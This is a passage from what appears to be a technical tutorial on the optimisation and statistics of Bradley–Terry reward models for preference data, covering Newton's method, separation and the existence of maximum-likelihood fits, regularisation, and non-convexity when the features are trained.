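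The errors after the first three steps of Newton's method are 0.0986, 0.0023 and 0.0000013. Each is roughly a quarter of the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits about doubles with every step near the solution. Gradient descent with step size 1/M = 4 also reaches 1.000 on its first step, then 1.076, 1.093 and 1.097. Its error shrinks by a factor of about four per step, and it needs nine steps to match the accuracy Newton's method reaches in three.

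Plain Newton steps can diverge even when the loss is convex. If we start the same problem at w = 4, where the curve is nearly straight, the first step goes to −9.1 and the second to about 6,950. A backtracking line search fixes this by shortening the step until the loss falls enough. From w = 4, halving the step twice brings the weight to 0.72, and the method then converges quickly.

For d features, each Newton step builds the d × d Hessian matrix and solves a linear system, which takes on the order of d³ operations. That is manageable for 2,048 features. When it isn't, quasi-Newton methods replace the Hessian with an approximation that takes less computation.

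The crudest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use it to score a software agent's attempts at a programming task. The model that produced the attempts, up to eight per task, also compares them in pairs and labels each preference slight, clear or strong. A ridge-penalised Bradley–Terry fit, which weights these labels 1, 2 or 3, turns the comparisons into scores. With so few comparisons, the fit needs the penalty because an attempt that wins all of them would otherwise have no finite best score. The diagonal method also needs a reduced step size. With two attempts and a small penalty, its full step is almost twice as long as Newton's, because the diagonal leaves out the interaction between the two scores, where raising one and lowering the other both widen the margin.

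### Stopping on a certificate

Solvers often stop when the loss has almost stopped changing, but a slow solver far from the minimum can look the same. Strong convexity allows a proof instead. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, then for any other weights v,

f(v) ≥ f(w) + g · (v − w) + (μ/2)|v − w|²

The right-hand side is a bowl in v whose lowest value is f(w) − |g|²/(2μ). No weights anywhere can have a lower loss than that, so

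f(w) − min f ≤ |g|²/(2μ)

With μ = 0.01 from a ridge penalty and a gradient of length 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.0000005. The bound holds whichever solver produced w, so a developer can check the result without trusting the solver's code. It also explains the geometric rate in the table. Each step lowers the loss by at least |g|²/(2M), and |g|² is at least 2μ times the gap, so each step removes at least a fraction μ/M of the gap.

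The certificate gives a looser bound on the weights than on the loss. Strong convexity guarantees only that the weights are within |g|/μ of the best weights, here 0.01, so the loss can be correct to six decimal places while a weight is wrong in the second. The certificate also applies to the penalised loss, whose best weights differ from those of the unpenalised loss. In the 3-of-4 example, a penalty of 0.01 moves the best weight from 1.099 to 1.044 and the prediction from 75% to 74%.

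Without a penalty, the developer has to find μ another way. In the example, the gradient is negative at 0 and positive at 2, so the minimum lies between them. The curvature on that interval is at least 0.105, which can serve as μ. After two Newton steps the gradient is −0.00043, so the loss is at most 0.0000009 above its minimum. The true gap is 0.0000005.

### Steps beyond the safe limit

Keeping the step size below 2/M is sufficient for convergence but often not necessary. In the 3-of-4 example, 2/M is 8, but the curvature at the solution is only 3/16, so gradient descent is stable near the solution for any step size below 2 ÷ 3/16, or about 10.67. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* that with one feature and differences of equal size, as in this example, gradient descent converges from any starting point for every step size below this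 local limit. With a step size of 12, gradient descent from zero ends up alternating between weights of about 0.40 and 2.22.

With several features, a step size below the local limit no longer guarantees convergence. For any fraction of the local limit, however small, Meng and colleagues (2024) construct a two-dimensional dataset on which gradient descent with that step size cycles forever. The construction relies on a few very large examples that affect the gradient only when the weights enter certain regions. Cycles can also occur when all examples have the same length, and the 2025 paper reports one on unit-length data in 5,000 dimensions. When people's choices contain contradictions that no weights can explain, a constant step size is guaranteed to converge only if it is below 2/M.

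Most recent results concern separable data, which some set of weights predicts without error. There the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and any constant step size eventually works. Small steps need on the order of 1/ε iterations to bring the loss down to ε. A 2024 analysis reduced this to about 1/√ε by using a step size so large that the loss oscillates before it starts to fall steadily. Later work has asked how long the oscillation lasts:

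- With two features, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) bounds its length by a number that doesn't depend on the step size.
- With any number of features, Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, bound it by a power of log η. A step size of 1/ε therefore reaches loss ε in a number of iterations that grows only like a power of log(1/ε).
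- Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, show that the logarithm is unavoidable. For n examples and d features, the worst case grows like log η to the power min(n, d) − 2, which disproves a conjecture that the two-feature result holds in general.

Musat and Boumal (2026) prove in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* that, on a given separable dataset, a fixed number of steps reaches any target loss if the step size η is large enough. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' theorem because the worst dataset in that theorem changes with the step size, whereas Musat and Boumal fix the dataset first. Their proof divides the weights by η. As η grows, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so only the wrongly predicted examples still contribute to the update. Gradient descent then turns into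 the perceptron, an algorithm from 1958 that keeps adding misclassified examples to the weights until no example is misclassified. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, adapt the step size to the current loss and match the perceptron's classical step count, which no first-order method can beat in the worst case.

In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) explain why the oscillation doesn't diverge. Bouncing across a steep valley in the loss also pushes the weights along it, towards flatter ground, until the step size is no longer too large for the curvature. They also find that large steps can leave a sideways component in the weights that persists for any finite number of iterations. Since the direction of the weights determines how the model ranks responses, two runs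 with equally small losses can rank new responses differently.

A ridge penalty gives separable data a finite minimum, so arbitrarily large steps no longer work, but moderately large ones still help. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that for a small enough penalty, a constant step size of order 1/√λ cuts the number of iterations from the order of the condition number to the order of its square root. Nesterov's method achieves the same rate. For a few thousand fixed features, I would still use Newton's method or a quasi-Newton method with a line search, which makes the choice of step size much less important.

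### How close the fitted weights are to the true ones

Reaching the minimum doesn't make the weights correct, because the choices are a limited and noisy sample. Suppose people really do choose according to a Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward and true weights w\*. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

‖ŵ − w\*‖ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

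The left-hand side measures an error vector v by √(vᵀΣv + λ|v|²) instead of the ordinary distance. The term vᵀΣv is the mean of (v · xᵢ)² over the compared pairs, so when λ = 0 the left-hand side is the root mean square error in the margins of those pairs. In that case, an error in the length weight would not count if the two responses in every pair had the same length.

On the right-hand side, d is the number of features and n is the number of choices. Quadrupling n halves the first term's contribution. A smaller δ gives more certainty and raises the bound only through a logarithm. The paper doesn't specify the constant C, so the bound shows how the error scales but can't be used to compute error bars.

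The fit restricts the weights to length B or less and has no ridge penalty, so the λ in this bound is not a penalty strength. A positive λ means the left-hand side includes errors in directions that the comparisons don't cover. The data can't correct these errors, so the bound has an added λB² term. When the comparisons cover every direction in which the allowed weights can vary, λ can be zero.

The remaining constant, γ, is the lower bound on the logistic loss's curvature given earlier, 1/(2 + exp(m) + exp(−m)), where the largest allowed margin m is 2LB and L is the limit on the length of a feature vector. The proof uses 2LB, but the lemma's statement has LB, which appears to be a slip. For LB = 5, the lemma's version would give γ = 0.0066, about 150 times the correct value.

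Raising m from 2 to 10 cuts γ from about 0.105 to 0.000045. Since γ² multiplies n, the bound requires about five million times as many choices for the same accuracy. More choices are needed because strong preferences reveal little about how strong they are. At a margin of 10, people pick the favoured response 99.995% of the time. A few hundred choices will almost certainly all go the same way at a margin of either 10 or 12, so they can hardly distinguish the two.

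The bound exaggerates the problem, though, because it applies the worst curvature to every pair, while most pairs in a real dataset have smaller margins. Even when all margins are large, the large-sample variance of a single weight is 1/(np(1 − p)) for a feature difference of 1, so it grows like 1/γ rather than 1/γ². With 400 choices at a true probability of 75%, the standard error is about 0.12. Getting the same standard error at a margin of 10 takes about 1.65 million choices, roughly 4,000 times as many, which is still impractical.

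Zhu and colleagues note that their argument still holds if the solver stops within a small gap of the minimum, with that gap as an extra term. A certified gap of 0.0000005 is tiny next to the ratio of features to pairs, d/n, which is about 0.26 for 2,048 features and 8,000 pairs. Running the solver for longer would therefore not help, but collecting more choices would.

### Ranking chatbots

Public chatbot leaderboards fit this kind of model. In the arena that Sun and colleagues describe, each language model took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A comparison between language models A and B has a feature value of +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for every other language model. The weights are the language models' scores, which are fitted by logistic regression.

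In August 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena added style features, because voters seemed to reward long and heavily formatted answers. The new columns compare the two responses' lengths and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each entry is the difference divided by the sum, so a response of 300 tokens against one of 100 gets 0.5 before standardisation. Although this ratio can't be split into one response's feature minus the other's, it is fixed before the fit, so the margin is still linear in the weights and the loss is still convex. There are fewer than 150 columns, so Newton's method needs only a small matrix, however many votes there are. Length had by far the largest style coefficient, and adjusting for style noticeably lowered GPT-4o mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

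### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Leaderboards collect votes easily, but someone teaching a robot will answer perhaps a few dozen questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs whose feature difference x is poorly covered so far, meaning that xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x is large. This criterion ignores the predicted margin, which also affects how informative a choice is. With one feature, a choice's information about the weight is p(1 − p)x². If x can take any size, this is greatest at a margin of about 2.4, where the favourite's predicted chance of winning is 92%. An evenly matched pair of nearly identical options gives little information because x is small.

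Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia developed such a method for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). A person watches two short trajectories of a simulated car and picks the better one. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as speed, heading and distance from other cars. The method keeps a probability distribution over weights rather than a single best set, and searches for a pair of trajectories where either choice would eliminate as much of the distribution as possible. In the paper, a choice with margin m has likelihood min(1, exp(m)), which corresponds to the loss max(0, −m). That loss is convex, so the distribution can't split into separate peaks, which makes it much easier to sample from.

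Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) later generated the questions in batches, because searching for each one separately kept people waiting. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found that, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, showing the person the same trajectory twice maximises the original criterion, even though the answer gives no information. They instead chose questions by expected information gain, which also favours comparisons that people find easy to answer.

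## When no finite or unique best fit exists

Convexity ensures that any local minimum is global, but not that a minimum exists or is unique. The loss can keep falling as the weights grow, or a line of weights can share the lowest value. Both are common with a language model's features. The symptoms are huge weights, a singular Hessian or a solver that never finishes. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) note in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that people tend to blame the optimiser or its starting values.

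### Choices without contradictions

Suppose people in the 3-of-4 example had chosen the first option all four times. The mean loss is then log(1 + exp(−w)), which is 0.313 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. Every increase in w lowers the loss, so no finite weight is best. As w grows, the predicted probability of choosing the first option approaches 100%, based on only four choices.

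Adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)w² restores a minimum at the weight where 1 − σ(w) = λw. With λ = 0.1 the weight is 1.63 and the prediction is 84%. With λ = 0.01 they are 3.36 and 97%, and with λ = 0.001 they are 5.25 and 99.5%. The choices show only that the first option is better, so the fitted size of the difference depends on the penalty. The penalty mattered much less in the 3-of-4 example because the one dissenting choice already limited the weight.

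With several features, the same thing happens whenever the data are separable, since doubling weights that predict every choice doubles every margin. Statisticians call this complete separation. A partial version, quasi-complete separation, is easier to miss because the loss levels off well above zero and most of the weights look normal. For example, if we add two comparisons to the 3-of-4 data in which a response that refuses to answer loses to one that doesn't, and give refusal its own feature, the refusal weight goes to minus infinity while the other weight settles at 1.0986 as before.

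The general condition covers both cases. Let xᵢ be the feature difference for choice i, chosen minus rejected. A finite best fit exists exactly when no weights w satisfy

w · xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, with w · xᵢ > 0 for at least one i

Data that meet this condition are said to overlap. Albert and Anderson established the result for logistic regression in 1984, and Sablica and colleagues extend it to probit models, rankings and many other categorical models. Their existence proof doesn't use convexity. If the data overlap, moving the parameters far enough in any direction that affects the margins makes some observed choice extremely improbable, so the search for a minimum can stay within a bounded region.

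### Thousands of features

When there are at least as many features as choices, the choices are almost always separable. If the n feature differences xᵢ are linearly independent, some w satisfies w · xᵢ = 1 for every i, and this w predicts every choice correctly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument for data with far more features than observations.

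Separation is also common with fewer features than choices. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that if feature differences are in general position and the ratio of features to choices is above one half, coin-flip choices are separable with probability approaching one in large samples. The chance of separating n such choices with d features equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 coin tosses. With 2,048 features and 4,000 choices, a linear reward model therefore has about a 94% chance of being able to reproduce every choice, even though the choices contain no information.

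Real preferences make separation easier because the labels already correlate with some direction in feature space. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the threshold ratio of features to choices for Gaussian features and logistic choices. This threshold falls from one half towards zero as the true margins grow. It is about 0.345 when the margins' standard deviation is 2, so 2,048 features would separate up to about 5,900 choices. At a standard deviation of 4, it is about 0.22, and 2,048 features would separate the 8,000 pairs in *OR Else*.

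The change is abrupt. In one set of simulations with 4,000 observations, 90% of them with the same label, and a model with an intercept, the predicted threshold was 0.255. A finite fit existed in every run with a ratio below 0.24 and in none above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the theory to elliptical feature distributions and other models of binary choice. A language model's hidden states need not follow any such distribution, so these thresholds are a reason to test a dataset but can't replace the test.

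### Testing by linear programming

A linear programme maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and standard solvers find its exact optimum. To test for separation, the developer chooses w to

maximise w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ, subject to w · xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and every weight between −1 and 1

Setting w = 0 always satisfies the constraints and gives a total of zero. If zero is the maximum, the data overlap and a finite fit exists. If the maximum is positive, the maximising w is a direction in which the loss falls forever. The limits on the weights serve only to stop the solver from scaling up such a direction without end. Candès and Sur use this programme, with an intercept, to check their simulated datasets.

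There is also a certificate for overlap. Sablica and colleagues show that the data overlap exactly when u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ = 0 for some positive multipliers u₁, …, uₙ. At a finite minimum, the residuals 1 − pᵢ are such multipliers, because they are positive and the gradient is zero. In the 3-of-4 example, three residuals of 0.25 balance one of 0.75. However, a solver's gradient is never exactly zero, and it also becomes tiny on separable data, so a small gradient doesn't show whether the data overlap.

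Software warnings are also an unreliable test of whether a finite best fit exists. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, fit a logistic regression to a survey of 659 people about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited the lake, so the fee's coefficient should be infinite. The standard R function returned 15.98 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, and gave no warning. An analyst who trusted that p-value would drop the fee from the model, even though paying it perfectly predicted a visit.

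For large datasets, the developer can start by checking a subset. If the subset overlaps and its feature differences span the same space as the full data, the full data overlap too. If the subset is separable, the full data may still overlap, because the remaining choices may contradict the separation. Quasi-complete separation is harder to detect because it depends on some margins being exactly zero, which rounding errors can hide. Rusch and colleagues therefore offer exact rational arithmetic, though their exact solver can be slow on large problems.

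### Scores without features

When each item has its own free score, as on a chatbot leaderboard, the test needs only a graph of which items beat which. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fit scores exist if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. The relative scores are determined only if every split also has at least one comparison between the two groups.

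Suppose A beats B twice, B beats A once, and A and B each beat C once. Splitting the items into {A, B} and {C} violates the condition, so C's score falls without limit. The difference between A and B has a finite best value, log 2, because the games against C stop affecting it as C's score falls. One win for C over A would make all three scores finite.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, turn this into a procedure. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and look for paths:

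- If paths lead both ways between two items, the fitted probability is strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a path leads only from i to j, the fitted probability that i wins is 1.
- If neither item can reach the other, the data leave the probability undetermined. This happens to A and B if the only results are that each of them beat C.

Comparing more pairs doesn't necessarily help. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that even a fully connected set of comparisons can fail Ford's condition. Repeating comparisons of the same pairs helps if upsets are possible. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that every compared pair has wins in both directions. That satisfies Ford's condition if the comparisons connect all the items. For ten items, where the strongest beats the weakest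 10 times in 11, the bound guarantees a 95% chance only once each pair has been compared 79 times. The bound is very cautious, because a single cycle of wins through all ten items would satisfy the condition.

Preference data for language models fail the condition when each response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues describe. The graph is then a collection of separate arrows. Within each pair, the fitted gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores grows without bound, and the comparisons don't determine how scores from different pairs relate.

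### Flat directions

Even a finite best fit may not be unique. If a nonzero vector v satisfies v · xᵢ = 0 for every choice, adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves every margin and the loss unchanged. With free scores, adding the same number to every score also leaves them unchanged. Fixing the sum of the scores at zero removes this ambiguity. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that, under Ford's condition, any linear constraint that rules out a common shift gives a unique fit.

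Zhu and colleagues impose the sum-to-zero constraint on the weights of a general linear reward. The constraint suits free scores but makes little sense for arbitrary features. The weights in the egg example, 2 and −0.5, don't sum to zero, so the constraint would exclude them even if they were correct.

A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, also creates a flat direction if people only compare responses to the same prompt. Its weight doesn't affect which response to a given prompt ranks higher, but it does affect how rewards compare across prompts, so the data leave those comparisons undetermined.

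When features are collinear, many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Suppose that in every training pair the response that answers the question is also 100 words shorter, so that all differences are multiples of (1, −1). The weights (2.5, 0), (2, −0.5) and (0, −2.5) all give the egg pair a margin of 2.5. For a new pair of equally long responses, only one of which answers the question, they predict 92%, 88% and 50%. The data determine a new pair's margin if and only if its feature difference is a linear combination of the training differences. This holds for every possible new pair when the rank of the table of training differences equals the number of features, which the developer can check. With fewer training pairs than features, there are always directions in which the weights can change without affecting the fit.

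A ridge penalty picks the shortest weight vector among those that fit equally well. For a margin of 2.5, this is (1.25, −1.25), which gives the new pair 78%. This choice is a convention rather than a finding about people's preferences, and it depends on the units of the features. If the developer measured length in tens of words, the training difference would be (1, −10), the shortest vector would put almost all the weight on length, and the same new pair would get 51%.

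Gradient descent without a penalty has a similar bias. Each step adds a combination of the feature differences, so the weights never move along a flat direction. Their component in that direction stays at its initial value, which is zero if the weights start at zero. If the weights start at random values, two runs can reach the same loss but give different predictions for new pairs.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

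On separable data, gradient descent has no finite destination, but it does have a direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that with a small enough step size the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin separator: among weight vectors of the same length, it makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

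This happens because a pair with a large margin m has a residual of about exp(−m), which scales its contribution to the gradient. As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and the later steps mostly increase those margins.

The loss falls like 1/t in the number of steps t, but the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving that error requires roughly squaring the number of steps. For example, if nine choices have feature difference (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), the maximum-margin direction weights the two features equally and so lies 45° from the first axis. With step size 4, gradient descent from zero brings the weight vector to 32° after 100 steps, 38° after 10,000 and 41° after a million, when the mean loss is about 0.0000005.

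In the limit, nine unanimous choices have no more effect than one. A ridge penalty of 0.01 gives weights of 3.28 and 1.63, so the better-supported feature keeps the larger weight. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights again approaches the maximum-margin direction.

The limit also depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum did not change it, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, reached a different limit.

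Soudry and colleagues warn against stopping training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. If the limiting direction misorders even one held-out pair, that pair's loss eventually grows like log t, even while the model gets better at ordering the others. In their image-classification experiment, which used a neural network, so the linear theorem doesn't strictly apply, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that the model isn't really getting worse, which is fair if only the ranking matters. But a developer who uses the predicted probabilities is relying on an increasingly overconfident model.

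### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the fitted weight for one feature with a difference of 1. The ridge penalty applies to the mean loss, and the priors apply to the total loss.

| Method | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 400 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.10 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian prior, variance 2.5 | 0.74 | 1.63 | 5.25 |
| Weight at most 3 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
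| Log-F(1,1) prior | 0.85 | 2.20 | 6.69 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 0.81 | 2.21 | 7.41 |
| Six gradient steps of size 4 | 1.10 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With a fixed ridge penalty on the mean loss, 400 unanimous choices give the same estimate as four. A Gaussian prior with variance s² is equivalent to a ridge penalty with λ = 1/(ns²), where n is the number of choices, so the penalty weakens as n grows. A developer who tunes λ on a small sample should therefore tune it again after collecting more data.

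Bounding the weights, as Zhu and colleagues do, guarantees a minimum because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set always has one. The bound has no effect on the 3-of-4 fit. On separable data the best weights lie on the boundary, so the bound determines how confident the fitted model is, as λ does.

The log-F(1,1) prior amounts to adding half a win and half a loss for each feature. These are ordinary logistic losses, so the total stays convex. A Cauchy prior with scale s adds log(1 + (w/s)²) for each weight w, which curves downward when |w| exceeds s. This prior shrinks large weights less than the log-F(1,1) prior does, but the total may no longer be convex.

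Rusch and colleagues describe Firth's correction, which is equivalent to a Jeffreys prior, as a popular remedy. It matches the log-F result in this table, but the penalised loss can be non-convex when feature differences vary in size. For two correctly predicted choices with differences of 1 and 10, the total penalised loss is 0.53 at w = 0.5, 1.12 at w = 1 and 1.15 at w = 1.5. The middle value is above the average of the other two, so the loss is not convex.

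Economists often prefer not to modify the likelihood. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, recommend setting aside the perfectly predicted observations and fitting the rest, which leaves the finite coefficients unchanged. This works well for interpreting those coefficients. But a reward model also has to score new responses, and an infinite weight on refusal would override everything else whenever two responses differ on that feature. Dropping the refusal feature would be worse, because it would discard a strong predictor.

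Early stopping has some theoretical support. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies separable samples from a non-separable population, which is the likely situation with noisy human choices and thousands of features. It finds that stopping early gives better-calibrated probabilities and needs fewer samples than running gradient descent to its limit. But the early-stopped fit depends on the starting point, the step size and the solver. With a ridge penalty, any solver that reaches the minimum gives the same answer, and the developer can certify it.

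The penalty that gives the best ranking may not give the best confidence. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits prediction error into calibration error, which rescaling the predictions can reduce, and refinement error, which it can't. The paper proposes minimising refinement error first and calibrating afterwards. In one example, its model of logistic regression predicts that this lowers the loss by 2%. A reward model can be calibrated by multiplying every margin by one positive number fitted to held-out choices. This fit is also convex, but if the model orders no held-out pair wrongly, the held-out data are separable too and the best multiplier is infinite.

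## How training the features destroys convexity

With fixed features, the margin is linear in the weights, so all of the training loss's curvature comes from the per-example loss function. If the developer also trains the network that produces the features, the margin itself curves, which adds a second term to the Hessian that can be negative.

### The two terms of the Hessian

Let mᵢ be the margin of choice i as a function of all the trained parameters, and let ℓ be the per-example loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of the total loss is

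∇L = ℓ′(m₁)∇m₁ + … + ℓ′(mₙ)∇mₙ

Both factors in each product depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms per choice:

H = Σᵢ ℓ″(mᵢ)∇mᵢ∇mᵢᵀ + Σᵢ ℓ′(mᵢ)∇²mᵢ

Here ∇²mᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. The first sum has the same form as the Hessian for fixed features, with ∇mᵢ replacing the feature difference. As before, it has no negative eigenvalues because the loss is convex in the margin.

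The second sum is zero when the margin is linear and can otherwise have either sign. The logistic loss always has a negative slope, so where a margin curves upward, its term in the sum adds negative curvature to the loss.

For a reward model with a linear head, we can show that the loss is almost never convex. Write the margin as w · d(θ), where w holds the head's weights, θ holds the network's parameters and d is the feature difference. At w = 0 every margin is zero whatever θ is, so the loss doesn't change with θ and the Hessian's diagonal entry for each network parameter is zero. The entry that pairs weight wₖ with network parameter θⱼ is

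−½ × the derivative with respect to θⱼ of the total difference in feature k

where the total runs over all the choices. A symmetric matrix with a zero on its diagonal and a nonzero entry elsewhere in the same row has a negative eigenvalue. The loss is therefore not convex if adjusting any network parameter changes the total difference between the features of chosen and rejected responses. A network for which no adjustment did so would hardly be worth training.

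Whether the second sum matters late in training depends on the loss. The squared loss (m − 1)² has slope 2(m − 1) and second derivative 2, so as the fit becomes exact, the slope goes to zero and only the first sum remains. For the logistic loss, the slope −(1 − p) and the second derivative p(1 − p) both shrink as the predicted probability p of the observed choice rises. But the ratio of the slope's magnitude to the second derivative is 1/p, which approaches 1, so the second sum can still matter.

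For example, suppose one weight w and one network parameter θ give a single choice the margin w + θ². At w = 5 and θ = 0, the model already gives the choice a probability of 99.3%. The logistic loss has curvature 0.0066 along w and −0.0134 along θ, so the negative curvature is twice as large as the positive. With the squared loss, an exact fit at w = 1 and θ = 0 has curvatures of 2 and 0. (For some networks the margin's gradient grows during training, which does make the first sum dominate. The logistic loss alone doesn't ensure it.)

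### Refitting the 3-of-4 data

The earlier example with one feature, in which people chose the first option in 3 of 4 comparisons, had a single minimum at weight log 3. Now let the reward be u · v · x. The parameter v is a very small feature map that turns x into the feature vx, and u is the head's weight. The feature difference before v acts on it is still 1, so the mean loss is

f(u, v) = ¾ log(1 + exp(−uv)) + ¼ log(1 + exp(uv))

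Any u and v with uv = log 3 give the same best fit as before, with a loss of 0.562. Two such points are (1.048, 1.048) and (−1.048, −1.048). If the loss were convex, their midpoint (0, 0) would have a loss of at most 0.562, but the reward there is zero for every option, so the loss is 0.693.

The gradient is (σ(uv) − ¾)(v, u), so it vanishes at (0, 0). The Hessian there has zeros on its diagonal and −0.25 in its off-diagonal entries, which gives eigenvalues of 0.25 and −0.25. The loss falls if u and v move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions, so the origin is a saddle point.

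Zero was a good starting point for the fixed-feature fits, but here gradient descent from zero never moves. From (1, −1) with small steps, the two parameters stay equal in size and opposite in sign as they shrink towards the saddle at zero. Almost any other starting point avoids the saddle, which is one reason to start networks at random values.

Training the features also means that no single step size is safe everywhere. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature across the valley is (3/16)(u² + v²). This is 0.41 at (1.048, 1.048) and 18.75 at (10, 0.11), although each option's reward is the same at both points. Gradient descent is stable near the first point for step sizes below about 4.9, but near the second only for step sizes below about 0.11. The valley continues to ever larger values of u, so the curvature is unbounded and the whole surface has no smoothness constant M.

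A ridge penalty of (λ/2)(u² + v²) can restore convexity, but only when it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the choices. The penalised loss is convex when λ is at least 0.75, but for any λ of at least 0.25 its minimum is at u = v = 0, where the model has no preference.

Still, the example has no bad local minimum, meaning one whose loss is above the lowest possible. The gradient vanishes only at the origin and where uv = log 3. Deep linear networks, which multiply several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, typically have no bad local minima either. In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved that when these networks are trained with squared loss, the loss is non-convex, but every local minimum is global and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle.

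*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) extended the result to other differentiable losses, provided that the hidden layers are wide enough and that every stationary point of the loss, as a function of the product of the weight matrices, is a global minimum. The logistic loss meets the second condition because it is convex in that product.

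Kawaguchi also found that deeper linear networks have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. With a reward of u · v · w · x, for instance, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the origin, so you can't tell that a lower loss is nearby even by checking the curvature.

### Interchangeable hidden units

The two minima at (1.048, 1.048) and (−1.048, −1.048) exist because flipping both signs leaves the reward unchanged. Larger networks have many more symmetries of this kind. Take a network with one hidden layer,

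r(x) = a₁h(v₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₖh(vₖ · x + bₖ)

where h is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies to its input. The order of the units is arbitrary. Exchanging all the parameters of units 1 and 2 moves the network to a different point in parameter space with the same rewards and the same loss.

The argument used earlier for mixtures of rater types also applies here. Reordering the network's units doesn't change the loss, so if the loss were convex, the average of the parameters over all orderings would fit the choices at least as well as the original parameters. But the average gives all k units the same parameters, so the network in effect has only one unit. The loss is therefore not convex whenever k different units can fit the choices better than k identical units.

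For example, suppose people dislike responses that are either too long or too short, and let x be a response's length minus the ideal, in hundreds of words. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them can represent the preference:

r(x) = −ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)

When people choose a response of ideal length over one that is 100 words off, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. Swapping the input weights 2 and −2 leaves the rewards and the loss unchanged. Halfway between the two arrangements, both weights are zero, so every response gets the same reward and the loss rises to 0.693.

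A head with 512 distinct hidden units, like the one described at the start, has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. ReLU networks also have continuous symmetries, since multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves every reward unchanged. These equivalent settings of the weights do no harm by themselves, because they are all equally good and the algorithm has to find only one.

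### Local minima that are not global

One of the oldest constructions of bad local minima uses only one neuron. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth apply the logistic function to a weighted sum of inputs and measure the squared difference from a target between 0 and 1. They show that n examples with d inputs each can produce ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. For instance, ten examples with two inputs each can produce 25 local minima.

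The construction relies on saturation. The squared loss is bounded here, so an example with very large inputs contributes a nearly constant loss except in a narrow range of weights, where it can create a dip. Examples of different sizes create dips in different places, and the dips don't cancel out. The random-answer loss had two minima for the same reason. The result doesn't cover the logistic loss, which is unbounded. Auer and colleagues point out that the logistic loss is convex for the same neuron.

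Yun and colleagues' construction is closer to what happens in a reward model, although they state it for squared loss. Their network has one hidden layer of at least two ReLUs or similar units, and the data are such that no linear model fits them perfectly. The construction has two steps:

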